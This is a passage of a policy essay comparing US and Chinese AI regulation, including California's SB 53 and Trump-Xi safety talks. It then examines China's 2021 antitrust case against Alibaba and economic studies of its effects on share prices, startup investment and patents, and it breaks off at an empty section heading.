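Trump wrongly said in the CBS interview that China had no such restrictions. The Star reported that Chinese AI companies have to comply with more regulations than their global competitors. In the same article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the law requires "quite different" testing of OpenAI and Alibaba before they deploy a product.

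The best American comparison is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, because many of the leading US developers are based there. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, so few startups need to worry about it. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people or escaping its developer's control. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each.

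The developer does not need California's permission to launch, whereas a public chatbot in China must first complete a security assessment and filing. For an ordinary consumer product, the Chinese requirement is heavier, because a slow or dissatisfied regulator can keep the product off the market.

On catastrophic risk, the comparison goes the other way. SB 53 would require a large American developer to publish a safety report with every model release. In her Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31. She presents this as the Chinese industry's record until recently. Tencent has since released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of the most serious risks, the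 first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model.

The claim that China will not wait is false if it means that China has no rules and America therefore can't risk having any, as the facts above show. But it may well be true in the sense that Chinese companies will keep improving their models while American ones pause, despite all the Chinese rules. The filing requirement applies to services offered to the public in China, so a company can go on training its next model while it waits for approval of the last one. American proposals to slow down the most advanced systems would restrict the training itself, which no Chinese rule does.

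DeepSeek's success also shows that a company can rival the best American models while working under Chinese rules, though the rules may still have held it back. It is unclear whether the rules explain the remaining gap, since Chinese companies have worried much more about chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best AI chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

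*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) suggests that the fiercest pressure on American AI companies since ChatGPT has come from one another, although their executives often say that Chinese competition leaves them no choice but to race. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing without China, and a rule that bound both equally would give neither an advantage.

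### The Americans who disagree

Some of Trump's opponents think he is wrong about how rules affect AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he said it would build public trust while letting the AI industry thrive. His argument is close to the Chinese premise that safe products win users, and it lacks the same evidence. Newsom did not show that anyone who had been avoiding AI would start using it because developers had published safety plans.

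Distrust can slow the industry. Superville and Tang describe AI as a major issue in the 2026 election, with many communities trying to block the data centres that companies need. These residents mostly object to the loss of farmland, water use and electricity bills, so a law about catastrophic risk wouldn't reassure them, though one about who pays for new power lines might.

Other Americans agree with the White House that restrictions slow AI, and want them for that reason. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, assembled its experts to respond to the leaders' commitments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Trump attributed such warnings to unnamed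 "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

A slowdown that companies agree among themselves is not regulation. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had called for something stricter, a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Evidence that regulation reduces investment will not deter people who sign such a statement, because they largely want less investment in superintelligence.

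This makes the American argument difficult to settle with growth figures. If a perfect study showed that a rule had slowed AI by a year, the finding would count against Newsom's position, but Trump and the Future of Life Institute could both cite it in support of their own. Those two disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and whether the United States would lose more from an accident than from coming second.

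It is also fair to suspect the executives' motives. A slowdown that bound everyone would tend to keep the leading companies ahead, and two of the three executives who supported it run such companies. But Thorbecke writes that some employees at those two companies are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. She suspects the industry is learning that it can't please investors with products too dangerous to deploy, which would be a commercial reason for caution even without a law.

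### China as a warning and as an example

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, uses China as a warning against regulation. Heather (2025), a senior vice-president at the Chamber, opposes laws modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat the businesses that depend on them. He argues that China tried such rules on Alibaba and Tencent a year before Europe did, hoping to help smaller companies, and he cites a study that found less venture investment and fewer startups in the affected industries.

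The Chamber has an obvious interest here, since by Heather's own account these laws target leading American companies, though that doesn't make the study wrong. The study covers platforms for shopping, payments and similar services, under rules that took effect during a much wider crackdown. Heather's conclusion about government's ability to improve competition is much broader than the study supports, and applying the study to AI would require a further argument.

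His account of China is also hard to reconcile with the president's. The Chamber says Chinese companies suffered because their government regulated them, while Trump says they threaten to overtake America because their government doesn't. Both could be partly right if China's platform rules did damage and its AI rules are too light to do much. But an American who accepts that explanation also accepts that some AI rules do little harm. And if Chinese AI rules do hold companies back, the United States has more room to regulate without falling behind.

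Thorbecke thinks recent safety work in China is "punching holes" in what she calls America's favourite "but-China" argument, the claim that the United States can't slow down because China won't. Besides the companies' reports, she mentions a Shanghai safety laboratory that tested five leading models whose weights anyone can download and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. She adds that the Communist Party has little reason to let autonomous machines threaten its grip on power.

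Her evidence that Chinese developers worry about the same dangers is stronger than her evidence that they would slow down. Most of the examples are a few weeks old, and a developer can test a model before release and still build the next one as fast as possible. She herself doubts that the trend will be enough.

### "Joint guardrails"

If the US government mainly fears falling behind China, it should find limits that bind both countries easier to accept than limits on American companies alone. Trump and Xi have begun to discuss such limits, though it isn't clear what they have agreed.

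In 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced that they would resume official contacts on AI safety after a two-year break. They held the first dialogue around Xi's visit to Washington in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Trump said publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two leaders still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

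Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of Trump's speech against robust regulation. Afterwards Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is no more specific. It reports Xi as saying that the countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Thorbecke called that the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

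None of this restricts companies in either country, and the United States kept competing with China. Bessent said that US laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition. In the same week as the summit, the Commerce Department was tightening its licensing rules to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export controls by renting American chips in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

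Chinese commentators have noticed that pattern. Before the September talks, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety discussions could become another way to contain China's technological rise. The chip rules give some support to that concern. They also show that the Trump administration is willing to regulate AI companies' suppliers, at a cost to American chipmakers, when it wants to slow the technology down.

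### Where the governments differ

Much of the contrast between the two governments is in their wording. Both want AI to spread quickly and their own companies to lead. Both say that AI must stay under human control, and both make exceptions for protecting children. Officials in Beijing also worry about burdensome rules, a concern similar to Vance's. Singer told the New York Times that the Party wants to avoid regulation that "stalls growth and scares away investment", because its legitimacy depends on growth. Ding Xuexiang's brake metaphor also has an American counterpart, since Thorbecke ends her column by observing that the fastest race car is useless if its brakes don't work.

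The main disagreement is about who decides whether a chatbot can launch. A Chinese regulator can block its public release until the developer meets the government's requirements, many of which concern political speech. California lets the company decide but requires it to explain itself. Trump would prefer that states require less than that. He objects to states' rules on what models say, which he regards as a source of bias, whereas controlling what models say is a main purpose of China's rules.

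The governments also face different resistance. Trump could not get a moratorium on state laws through a Senate his own party controlled, and he has to persuade judges one law at a time. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that several large Chinese companies had lobbied successfully for changes to draft rules. Companies have had much less success once the leadership has decided to make an example of one of them.

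## The 2021 antitrust case against Alibaba

The leadership made its clearest example of Alibaba. China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, but as of the end of October 2020, mainland antitrust authorities had never publicly punished a Chinese internet company under it. Less than six months later, SAMR, the market regulator, imposed the largest antitrust fine in the country's history on Alibaba.

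### From Ant Group to tutoring

The platform campaign began with finance. In late October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised Chinese financial regulation in a speech in Shanghai. Shortly afterwards, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial technology affiliate, 48 hours before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised $37 billion, more than any before it (Fortune, 2021). On 10 November SAMR published draft antitrust rules for platforms, and the largest Chinese technology companies lost $260 billion of market value in two days (McGregor, 2020).

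In December, the Politburo (on 11 December, according to LatePost) and then the leadership's annual economic conference told officials to strengthen antitrust enforcement and prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", which became the campaign's slogan. "Disorderly" was not defined in the slogan, and an investor could reasonably have taken it as a warning about monopolies, risky lending or the political influence of rich founders.

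SAMR began investigating Alibaba on 24 December 2020, and the final Platform Guidelines followed on 7 February 2021. SAMR fined Alibaba on 10 April and began investigating the food-delivery company Meituan on 26 April. In July, the CAC began investigating DiDi, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. In October, SAMR fined Meituan about $530 million, equal to 3 percent of the company's domestic sales in 2020.

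Alibaba's case was unusual even within the campaign. According to ProMarket, SAMR had made 107 antitrust decisions against platforms by the end of 2024. Of these, 102 concerned mergers that companies had failed to report, and only four, including Alibaba's, concerned abuse of a dominant position. The fines totaled just over 22 billion yuan, and Alibaba paid about four-fifths of that.

Angela Zhang's *Agility Over Stability* (2021) traces the campaign to how China's leaders get information, whereas many Western newspapers explained the Ant decision as punishment for Ma's speech. In Zhang's account, the leaders know little about particular industries and leave the details to regulators. While national policy favoured innovation, regulators had little reason to confront successful companies or report problems to the leaders, so the problems grew until the leaders intervened and every agency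 hurried to look tough. She compares the result to a controller with only two states, like a basic thermostat that turns the heating fully on or off. If she is right, investors can infer little from a long lenient period about how regulators will behave next.

### How Alibaba made merchants choose

Alibaba runs the marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, where other businesses sell their goods. The case concerned a practice known in Chinese as "choose one of two", in which a platform pressures merchants to stay off its rivals' sites.

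According to SAMR's decision, Alibaba sorted merchants into seven tiers and pressured those in the top three, because famous brands attract shoppers, who attract more merchants. From 2015 it signed agreements with some of these merchants that barred them from opening shops on competing platforms or joining competitors' sales. More often, it made its demands orally. It told brands to downgrade their flagship shops on rival sites, limit the stock there or stay out of rivals' sales on 18 June and 11 November, China's main online shopping festivals. Sometimes it hinted at the demand by sending merchants screenshots of a rival's sale pages.

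Alibaba used software and manual checks to find merchants who had disobeyed. It took away some merchants' prominent positions during sales and put others on a "grey list", which barred them from its big promotions until they complied and passed an inspection. For a harsher punishment, it pushed a merchant's goods down the search results, where few shoppers would see them. SAMR found that most merchants on the grey list complied.

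In May 2019 three appliance brands closed their flagship shops on the rival platform Pinduoduo because they feared losing access to Alibaba's customers, Cortese and Wu reported in *China's new antitrust rules rein in sprawling marketplace platforms*. Another appliance maker, Galanz, stayed and signed an agreement with Pinduoduo the next month. It complained publicly after its products stopped appearing in search results on Alibaba's Tmall. Meituan used its commissions to discourage restaurants from working with competitors, charging 16 percent if they listed only with Meituan and 21 percent if they also used a competitor.

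Alibaba told SAMR that merchants had signed voluntarily and received extra promotion in return, and that it punished those who broke the agreements to protect its investment in them. This is a standard defence of exclusive contracts, and sometimes a good one. A manufacturer that trains a dealer's staff, for example, doesn't want the dealer to use them to sell a competitor's goods. SAMR replied that Alibaba had spent the money to attract shoppers to the platform as a whole, which it would have done anyway, and that some merchants who received oral demands got nothing in return.

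Alibaba also denied that it was dominant, and the figures support it more on this point. Its share of the service revenue of China's ten main online retail platforms fell from 86 percent in 2015 to 71 percent in 2019, and its share of the goods sold online fell from 76 to 62 percent. In 2020 Pinduoduo overtook it in annual buyers, with 788 million to Alibaba's 779 million, according to TechNode (2021). Alibaba was losing market share even while it forced merchants to choose between platforms, though it might have lost share faster without the practice. Both its shares also remained well above the 50 percent at which Chinese law lets the authorities presume dominance.

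Nobody argued these points in a public hearing. SAMR notified Alibaba of the intended penalty on 6 April and published the decision four days later, after the company had waived its right to respond. JD.com, another rival, later won its own antitrust case against Alibaba in court (Zhou, Peng and Liao, *Chinese Antitrust Litigation and Enforcement in the Wake of JD.com v. Alibaba*), which gives SAMR's findings some outside support.

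### A record fine, and a modest one

SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.78 billion), or 4 percent of its 2019 sales in China of 455.712 billion yuan. The legal maximum was 10 percent, and the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid 8 percent in 2015. Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021) suggested that Alibaba's cooperation explains the moderate rate. Alibaba had more than 312 billion yuan in cash, about 17 times the fine.

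SAMR also ordered Alibaba to stop restricting merchants, and attached a letter of guidance with 16 further requirements. Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* translated them. Alibaba had to make its search rankings neutral, publicly announce when it punished a merchant, open its services to other platforms and report on its compliance every year for three years. Several of these requirements have little to do with exclusivity, and SAMR has plenty of room to decide what counts as "neutral".

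Alibaba's chairman, Daniel Zhang, said that giving up exclusivity would have no material effect on the business. TechNode asked why, then, Alibaba had kept the practice through years of lawsuits and official warnings. An analyst told the outlet that exclusivity matters most while a marketplace is young. Zhang was also speaking to investors, whom he had reason to reassure.

### What investors thought it cost

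Economists often estimate the cost of such a case with an event study, which uses share prices to measure how much news changed a company's value. They first work out how the company's shares normally move with the market. Suppose the shares usually move by 1.2 percent when the market moves by 1 percent. If the market falls by 1 percent on the day of the news and the shares fall by 10 percent, the economists attribute 1.2 percentage points of the fall to the market and call the other 8.8 an abnormal return. They then add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case investors needed time to react.

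Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025) applied this method to Alibaba and its competitors in *The Impact of Antitrust Enforcement on China's Digital Platforms* and estimated the following abnormal returns.

| Period | Alibaba | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the investigation | −8.6 to −18.2 percent in Hong Kong; −8.3 to −13.9 percent in New York | Some rose; others showed no significant change |
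| Announcement of the fine | Up to +7.3 percent in Hong Kong and +9.2 percent in New York | JD.com fell |
| Whole investigation | −17 to −25 percent | JD.com −17 to −20 percent; a wider group −8 to −12 percent |

The $2.78 billion fine was small compared with the market value Alibaba lost. Khoo and colleagues calculated that it equalled 4.2 percent of the loss around the two announcements, after subtracting the rebound, and 1.8 percent of the loss over the whole investigation. Those percentages imply losses of about $66 billion and $154 billion. SAMR put Alibaba's market value in December 2020 at 4.12 trillion yuan, roughly $630 billion, so the losses were about 10 and 24 percent of that value.

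The fine was 16 percent of the loss in comparable European cases and 13 percent in American ones. At the European ratio, a fine of this size would imply a loss of only about $17 billion.

An event study works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else happens to the company that day. Investors in Alibaba had already seen the Ant listing collapse and the draft platform rules appear, so part of the loss probably came before the period Khoo and colleagues measured. On 24 December, when the investigation was announced, Alibaba's New York shares fell by 13 percent, their largest one-day drop on record, but financial regulators also summoned Ant to a meeting that day, according to Caixin's *Alibaba U.S.-Listed Shares Tumble Most Ever on China Monopoly Probe* (2020). An event study can't separate the effect of the antitrust investigation from the effect of the trouble at Ant.

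The estimate for the whole investigation is even less reliable. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) showed that standard event studies are particularly biased in volatile periods, over long horizons and when the timing of the event depends on market conditions. The first two conditions clearly applied to Alibaba, and the third may have too, if Chinese leaders tend to tighten control when the economy is strong.

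JD.com's result also makes it harder to attribute the whole 17 to 25 percent to the case against Alibaba. JD.com had complained about forced exclusivity and stood to gain from its end, yet it did almost as badly. Khoo and colleagues think that the investigation of one platform made investors expect tougher treatment of the others. If so, JD.com's fall was a further cost of the enforcement. But if something unrelated hurt both companies, the case may have cost Alibaba's shareholders much less than $154 billion.

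### Did rivals gain?

Rivals' share prices could help show whether investors expected more competition. If SAMR had freed merchants to sell elsewhere, other shopping platforms should have become more valuable.

In *Regulating big tech in China*, a magazine summary of a study she wrote with three colleagues, Shan Zhao reported that Alibaba's competitors gained value. Alibaba's abnormal return over seven days was −8.5 percent. The summary gives the figure for JD.com, Pinduoduo and the discount retailer Vipshop as −12 percent, but the minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the same passage says that their shares rose. The published paper, *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* by Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025), also concluded that an investigation in China raises the value of the target's competitors.

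Not every large platform gained. Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and JD.com together lost nearly $200 billion in market value in Hong Kong in the two trading sessions after the announcement, according to The Standard. Tencent and Meituan had less to gain from Alibaba's merchants than Pinduoduo did, and their size gave them more reason to fear being the next target. JD.com was both a direct competitor and a possible target, which may be why its results are hard to interpret.

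When SAMR announced the fine, Alibaba's share price rose and JD.com's fell. Huang and colleagues similarly found that the end of an investigation lowers the value of other leading platforms that use exclusive deals. The simplest explanation is that the case set a precedent, and investors feared that regulators would act against other platforms too. Three days after the fine, SAMR and other agencies summoned 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct such practices. But investors may instead have expected SAMR to cripple Alibaba, and valued JD.com less once they saw that its main competitor would stay strong. JD.com's share price would fall in either case, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is right.

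### The cost of not knowing

Alibaba's shares rebounded when it was fined, which is unusual. Khoo and colleagues attribute the rebound to the end of uncertainty about the penalty. Chinese law gave little guidance on which year's sales to base a fine on, whether to count foreign sales or what made an offence more serious, and political considerations could influence the outcome. Investors had therefore allowed for penalties much worse than the one Alibaba received.

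Investors were probably relieved that the case was over and that SAMR had not imposed other penalties, such as breaking up the company. A smaller fine than they had predicted is a less likely explanation for the rise in Alibaba's shares, because TechNode reported that the rumoured figure was about $1 billion and the company had to pay almost three times as much. Michael Norris, an analyst at the consultancy Agency China, thought that uncertainty had arguably hurt the share price more than the fine had.

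This is good evidence that regulatory uncertainty can cost a company more than a known penalty. But uncertainty may not account for nearly all of the $66 billion. Some of it was presumably profit that investors expected Alibaba to lose once merchants could leave, and some reflected the problems at Ant. The fine also didn't remove all of investors' fear. The largest estimated rebound in Hong Kong was 7.3 percent, after an initial fall of at least 8.6 percent, and by December 2021 the New York shares had dropped to $108.70, from $256.18 before the investigation.

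Researchers disagree about whether antitrust enforcement is more uncertain in China or in the West. Huang and colleagues found that European and American antitrust actions had only minor effects on the market value of US internet companies. Zhao argues that investors hardly react when a Western case begins because such cases take longer and have more uncertain outcomes than Chinese ones. Khoo and colleagues say that China's system is the more uncertain one.

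They can both be right if they mean different things. Once SAMR announces an investigation of a famous company, investors can be fairly sure that it will punish the company, but they can't tell how severely. In an EU or US case, investors don't know whether the company will lose, but they can expect years of appeals and a penalty within familiar limits.

### Competition and innovation

Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, and competition reduces a dominant company's profits. Alibaba's shares should therefore have fallen whether SAMR's order worked perfectly or SAMR was damaging a well-run company for political reasons.

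In January 2026, China's antitrust authorities began investigating competition in food delivery, where companies had been spending heavily on subsidies to take customers from one another. According to The Edge Singapore, Meituan's shares rose by as much as 8 percent and Alibaba's by as much as 5.4 percent because investors hoped the authorities would end the price war. That war had hurt shareholders but given customers cheaper meals. Judged by share prices, the 2020 investigation would be a failure and the 2026 one a success, regardless of what happened to prices, choice or new products.

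One analysis of 1,142 listed Chinese companies linked the new antitrust regime to lower market concentration between 2019 and 2022. But it measured concentration by companies' market values, and that measure falls when investors sell shares in the largest companies, even if no merchants or shoppers have switched platforms.

Profit margins are better evidence because they come from the business itself. Khoo and colleagues estimated how Alibaba would have performed without the investigation by building a "synthetic Alibaba", a weighted mix of similar companies chosen to resemble the real one beforehand. They concluded that the case reduced Alibaba's gross profit margins by 7 to 9 percent. Gross profit is what remains of sales after the direct costs of providing the goods or services. The estimate depends on how closely the mix matches Alibaba. If Alibaba moved into less profitable lines of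 business during those months and the comparison companies didn't, the estimate would include the effect of that move too.

Some of the lost margin may have gone to merchants. After the fine, Alibaba's management promised to spend billions on lowering merchants' costs. Song Peijian of Nanjing University told TechNode that the company's high margins had come partly from its monopoly, and likened its charges to a tax on merchants. On that view, Alibaba's loss was a gain for thousands of smaller businesses, and the rule could slow Alibaba while helping them grow. To confirm this, economists would need to know what merchants paid and how many of them began selling on other platforms.

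The evidence on innovation is weaker. SAMR reasoned that exclusivity had given merchants and rival platforms less incentive to try new things, but it offered no measurements. The State Anti-Monopoly Bureau's 2021 enforcement report, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, claimed that protecting fair competition had stimulated innovation.

By contrast, the only direct measurement for Alibaba shows that its profit margins and research and development spending both fell significantly after the penalty. The economists who examined its accounts concluded that a company with smaller monopoly profits has less reason to innovate. They recommended that the government combine antitrust enforcement with measures that protect platforms' incentives to do research. These declines matter for AI because SAMR described Alibaba as the country's largest provider of public cloud computing, with advanced AI technology.

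The decline is a reason to doubt the official claim, but the fine may not have caused it. A company whose shares have halved may cut research for many reasons, including a weak economy and stronger competitors. Research spending also doesn't measure innovation directly, and a dominant platform uses some of it to defend its position. The decision against Alibaba, for example, mentions software that monitored merchants on rival sites. Less innovation at Alibaba could still have been worthwhile if other companies innovated more as a result, but *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* found that fewer startups entered platform markets after the Platform Guidelines.

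## What the platform rules did to startups and investment

Officials expected the platform rules to bring in new companies by lowering barriers to entry, as SAMR promised in its draft Guidelines of November 2020. The final text of February 2021 also included the campaign's slogan about the "disorderly expansion of capital" in its first principle, which venture capitalists may have found less encouraging.

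### Why there should have been more startups

A large platform can deter founders before they start a company. If a startup makes a product that works alongside the platform, the platform can copy it and take the profit. Platform Papers' *The Kill Zone* describes an economic model in which founders who expect this avoid products closely tied to the platform and make something that doesn't compete with it directly.

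Zhou Xiang, who oversaw early-stage investments at the Chinese investment bank China Renaissance, said that venture capitalists had dropped deals because a tech giant might one day enter the startup's field. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *China Comes For Its Tech Giants* (2021), he predicted that the antitrust rules would create more space for startups.

But platforms also finance startups, buy them and send them customers, so restraining a platform can hurt the startups that depend on it. In *平台企业反垄断、数字经济创新与产业结构升级*, Guo and Liu (2023) used a model of the whole economy and found that antitrust action against platforms can promote innovation only if other digital companies have less power over prices than the platforms do. The case for action is stronger when the platforms are very large relative to the rest of the digital industry, or use data relatively inefficiently. They advised caution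 where platforms had greatly benefited consumers, or where enforcement was unlikely to make the industry more competitive.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists often test such a prediction by comparing industries a rule affects with those it doesn't. Suppose investors make 100 deals a year in food-delivery software and 100 in dental software. The government then restrains the food-delivery platforms, and the next year investors make 90 deals in food-delivery software and 120 in dental software.

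The number of food delivery deals fell by 10. If it would otherwise have grown as dental software did, it would have reached 120, so the estimated loss is 30 deals. This method is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in one group (+20) from the change in the other (−10).

The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which economists call parallel trends. They test it, as far as they can, by checking whether the groups moved together beforehand. The rule must also not affect the comparison group. Suppose five of the 120 dental deals used money investors had pulled out of food delivery. Without the rule, each industry would have had 115 deals, so food delivery lost 25 and the two industries together lost 20, but the method would still estimate a loss of 30.

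### Forty-one industries near the platforms

Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu applied this method to the Platform Guidelines in *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (*Management Science*, 2025). They followed 168 industries from February 2020 to January 2022, a year on either side of the Guidelines. In 41 of them, at least one of six platforms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DiDi, Meituan and JD.com) ran a substantial business or had invested in a leading company. Those 41 industries ranged from online shopping and payments to fitness apps and dating. The other 127 were the comparison group.

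After the Guidelines took effect, monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66 percent relative to the comparison group, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37 percent. These figures come from *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, a summary by the economists Rong, Sokol and colleagues of their own research. Most of the decline was in seed and other early-stage funding. The startups that did enter were also less likely to have business models like those of the big platforms.

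The prediction failed, at least in the first year, and the rules appear to have slowed startups and investment. *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, an earlier draft by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, has somewhat larger estimates of 26.73 and 18.72 percent. It also gives the raw averages, which show a smaller change in investment than the headline figure suggests.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after |
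|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 platform industries | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 |
| New firms, 41 platform industries | 5.91 | 2.90 |
| New firms, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 |

Investment in the platform industries fell slightly, but the fall was not statistically significant. About four-fifths of the gap between these industries and others comes from a boom in the others. That part of the gap is a loss only if the platform industries would have shared in the boom without the Guidelines.

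There is some reason to doubt that they would have, because the "year before" began in February 2020. If the first lockdowns pushed customers online, the other industries had more ground to recover in 2021, regardless of what SAMR did.

The monthly figures are partial evidence against this objection. In the five months before February 2021, the two groups' trends did not differ statistically significantly. The investment gap opened in February, while the gap in new firms grew gradually and became significant in April. However, the monthly estimates are imprecise, so an earlier gap of 20 percent could easily have gone undetected.

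### What else could explain the gap

Other government actions hit the same industries in the same months. The most obvious is the ban on for-profit tutoring, because tutoring was one of the 41 industries. When Rong and colleagues dropped six education-related industries, the estimated fall in investments was still about 25 percent, while the fall in new firms shrank from 19 to 15 percent. They also repeated the analysis using only the six months before and after the rules, and the fall in investments was even larger, at 33 percent. That period ended in July 2021, the month of the tutoring ban and the DiDi investigation, so neither event can explain most of the fall in investments.

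Alibaba's fine, the investigation of Meituan and the troubles at Ant are harder to rule out, because they happened earlier and involved the same platforms. The economists treat such cases as enforcement of the Guidelines. This is reasonable for studying the effects of the antitrust campaign, but it makes the study weaker evidence about what a similar law would do without the campaign.

One of their checks proves less than they claim. They picked 41 industries at random 500 times and estimated the "effect" of the Guidelines on each set. The average was close to zero, and the real estimate for investment was 3.6 standard deviations away from it. They concluded that other policies or shocks were unlikely to be responsible. But the test shows only that the real 41 industries had something in common that random ones lacked. A slump in consumer internet businesses would produce the same result.

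A better check compared each platform industry with the industry whose company descriptions were most similar. Investments fell by an estimated 28 percent and new firms by 17 percent, though the second figure was less certain. This makes it less likely that the main result only reflects a difference between internet companies and other companies.

If investors moved money from platform industries into the industries used for comparison, the method would exaggerate the loss. The published study found no sign of such a shift across industries or regions, according to Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce. The draft's main comparison leaves out 16 industries that the government favoured under its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan. Adding them back narrowed the investment gap slightly, to 24 percent, whereas a rush of deals into those industries should have widened it. This is evidence against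 the official premise that rules steer capital towards strategic technology, although the study counted deals and not the money in them.

Alibaba and Tencent were major investors in startups, so a fall in investment could simply mean that they had stopped investing. The economists therefore excluded the six platforms' own deals. But the platforms' retreat could still have discouraged other investors. A fund that backs a young shopping app may hope to sell it to Alibaba, and the app is worth less if Alibaba can't buy it.

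Research on large technology companies suggests that limits on acquisitions can affect startups and investment. In *Antitrust Enforcement and the Redirection of Platform M&A Strategy* (2026), Cheng, Sokol and Cennamo examined 6,901 acquisitions by 49 of these companies. After regulators in several regions became stricter around 2017, purchases of companies that duplicated the buyer's existing capabilities fell by 11.2 percent, mainly because buyers took over fewer young ones. *Big Tech Acquisition of Tech Start-Ups Encourages Greater Venture Capital Activity* (2023), a summary by the think tank ITIF of work by Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer, reports that venture investment rose in the parts of the industry where a big technology company had bought a startup.

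*互联网反垄断与投资影响报告（2021）*, a Chinese media group's report on antitrust and investment, records that Chinese authorities stopped the merger of the streaming platforms Huya and Douyu in 2021 and punished several giants for mergers they had failed to report. ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department in January 2022, the last month of the study. Part of the fall may therefore have happened because regulators deliberately made it harder for giants to buy up possible rivals.

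The draft counts each fund's participation separately, so a funding round with three funds counts as three investments. When the economists counted rounds instead, the estimated fall shrank from 27 to 18 percent. Part of the decline therefore came from fewer funds joining each round, not from startups raising money less often.

Investment counts also cannot show what the missing startups would have done. A decline in platform-like startups might mean that China lost a future rival to Alibaba, or only that it lost some imitations. The kill-zone model allows for the second possibility, because building a competing platform mainly to capture an existing platform's profits can waste resources. But the model also implies that founders should have moved closer to the giants' businesses once the rules restrained them, and founders moved away instead.

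One year is also a short time to judge competition. In the Quebec study of environmental rules, the estimated benefits appeared only after two years. A startup that benefited from access to Alibaba's merchants in 2021 might not have become a serious competitor until 2024. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern short-term effects.

Three of the four economists had recently done sponsored research or consulting for technology companies. Rong did so for Ant Group and Tencent, Zhu for ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, and Sokol for Meta. These ties are a reason to look closely at the study's checks, but most of the checks hold up well. Investment near the platforms almost certainly did worse than investment elsewhere. It is less certain how much of the difference the rules caused, or how much innovation China lost.

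### More patents after more policy

Research on patents seems to support the official argument. *Regulatory Innovation for Digital Platforms in the Data-Intelligence Era and Its Implications* (2025) reports that digital patents and online sales tended to rise after periods of more intense platform policy. Policy intensity correlated most strongly with patent applications three years later (0.56), patents granted two years later (0.56), and the value of online sales three years later (0.52).

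These results are much weaker support than they sound, because the index of "policy intensity" counts weighted words and doesn't measure how strict the rules were. The researchers collected 239 national policy documents from 2000 to July 2025, weighted words associated with platform policy, and added up the weighted counts. In the State Council's 2019 guidelines for the platform economy, "regulation" appears 45 times with a weight of 4.94, contributing 222 points to a total of 3,073. "Market" appears only 28 times but contributes 203 points because its weight is 7.24. A long document about helping platforms can easily outscore a short one that restricts them.

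The index reached one of its peaks in 2015, when the government was promoting "Internet Plus", a plan to spread internet use through the economy. A rise in patents after that year may mean that state support works, or that officials write more about technologies that are already growing quickly. Digital patents, online sales and government documents about platforms all increased greatly over these 25 years, and series that rise together often correlate even if none causes another.

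The researchers acknowledge that they found correlations, not causes, but they conclude that restrictive policies may slow sales at first while redirecting innovation towards trust and safety. Their index can't show this because it combines restrictive and supportive policies. The index also provides little evidence about the 2021 campaign, since with a lag of two or three years, only the last part of the data could reflect it.

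Patents would be an imperfect measure of innovation even with a better index. The same paper cites earlier research by Chen and colleagues that found data-protection measures increased the quantity of innovation but reduced its quality. The patent results don't show that the platform rules helped anyone innovate. They are also compatible with the fall in startups, because large companies can file more patents while fewer new companies enter.

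### Did new startups fall by 98 percent?

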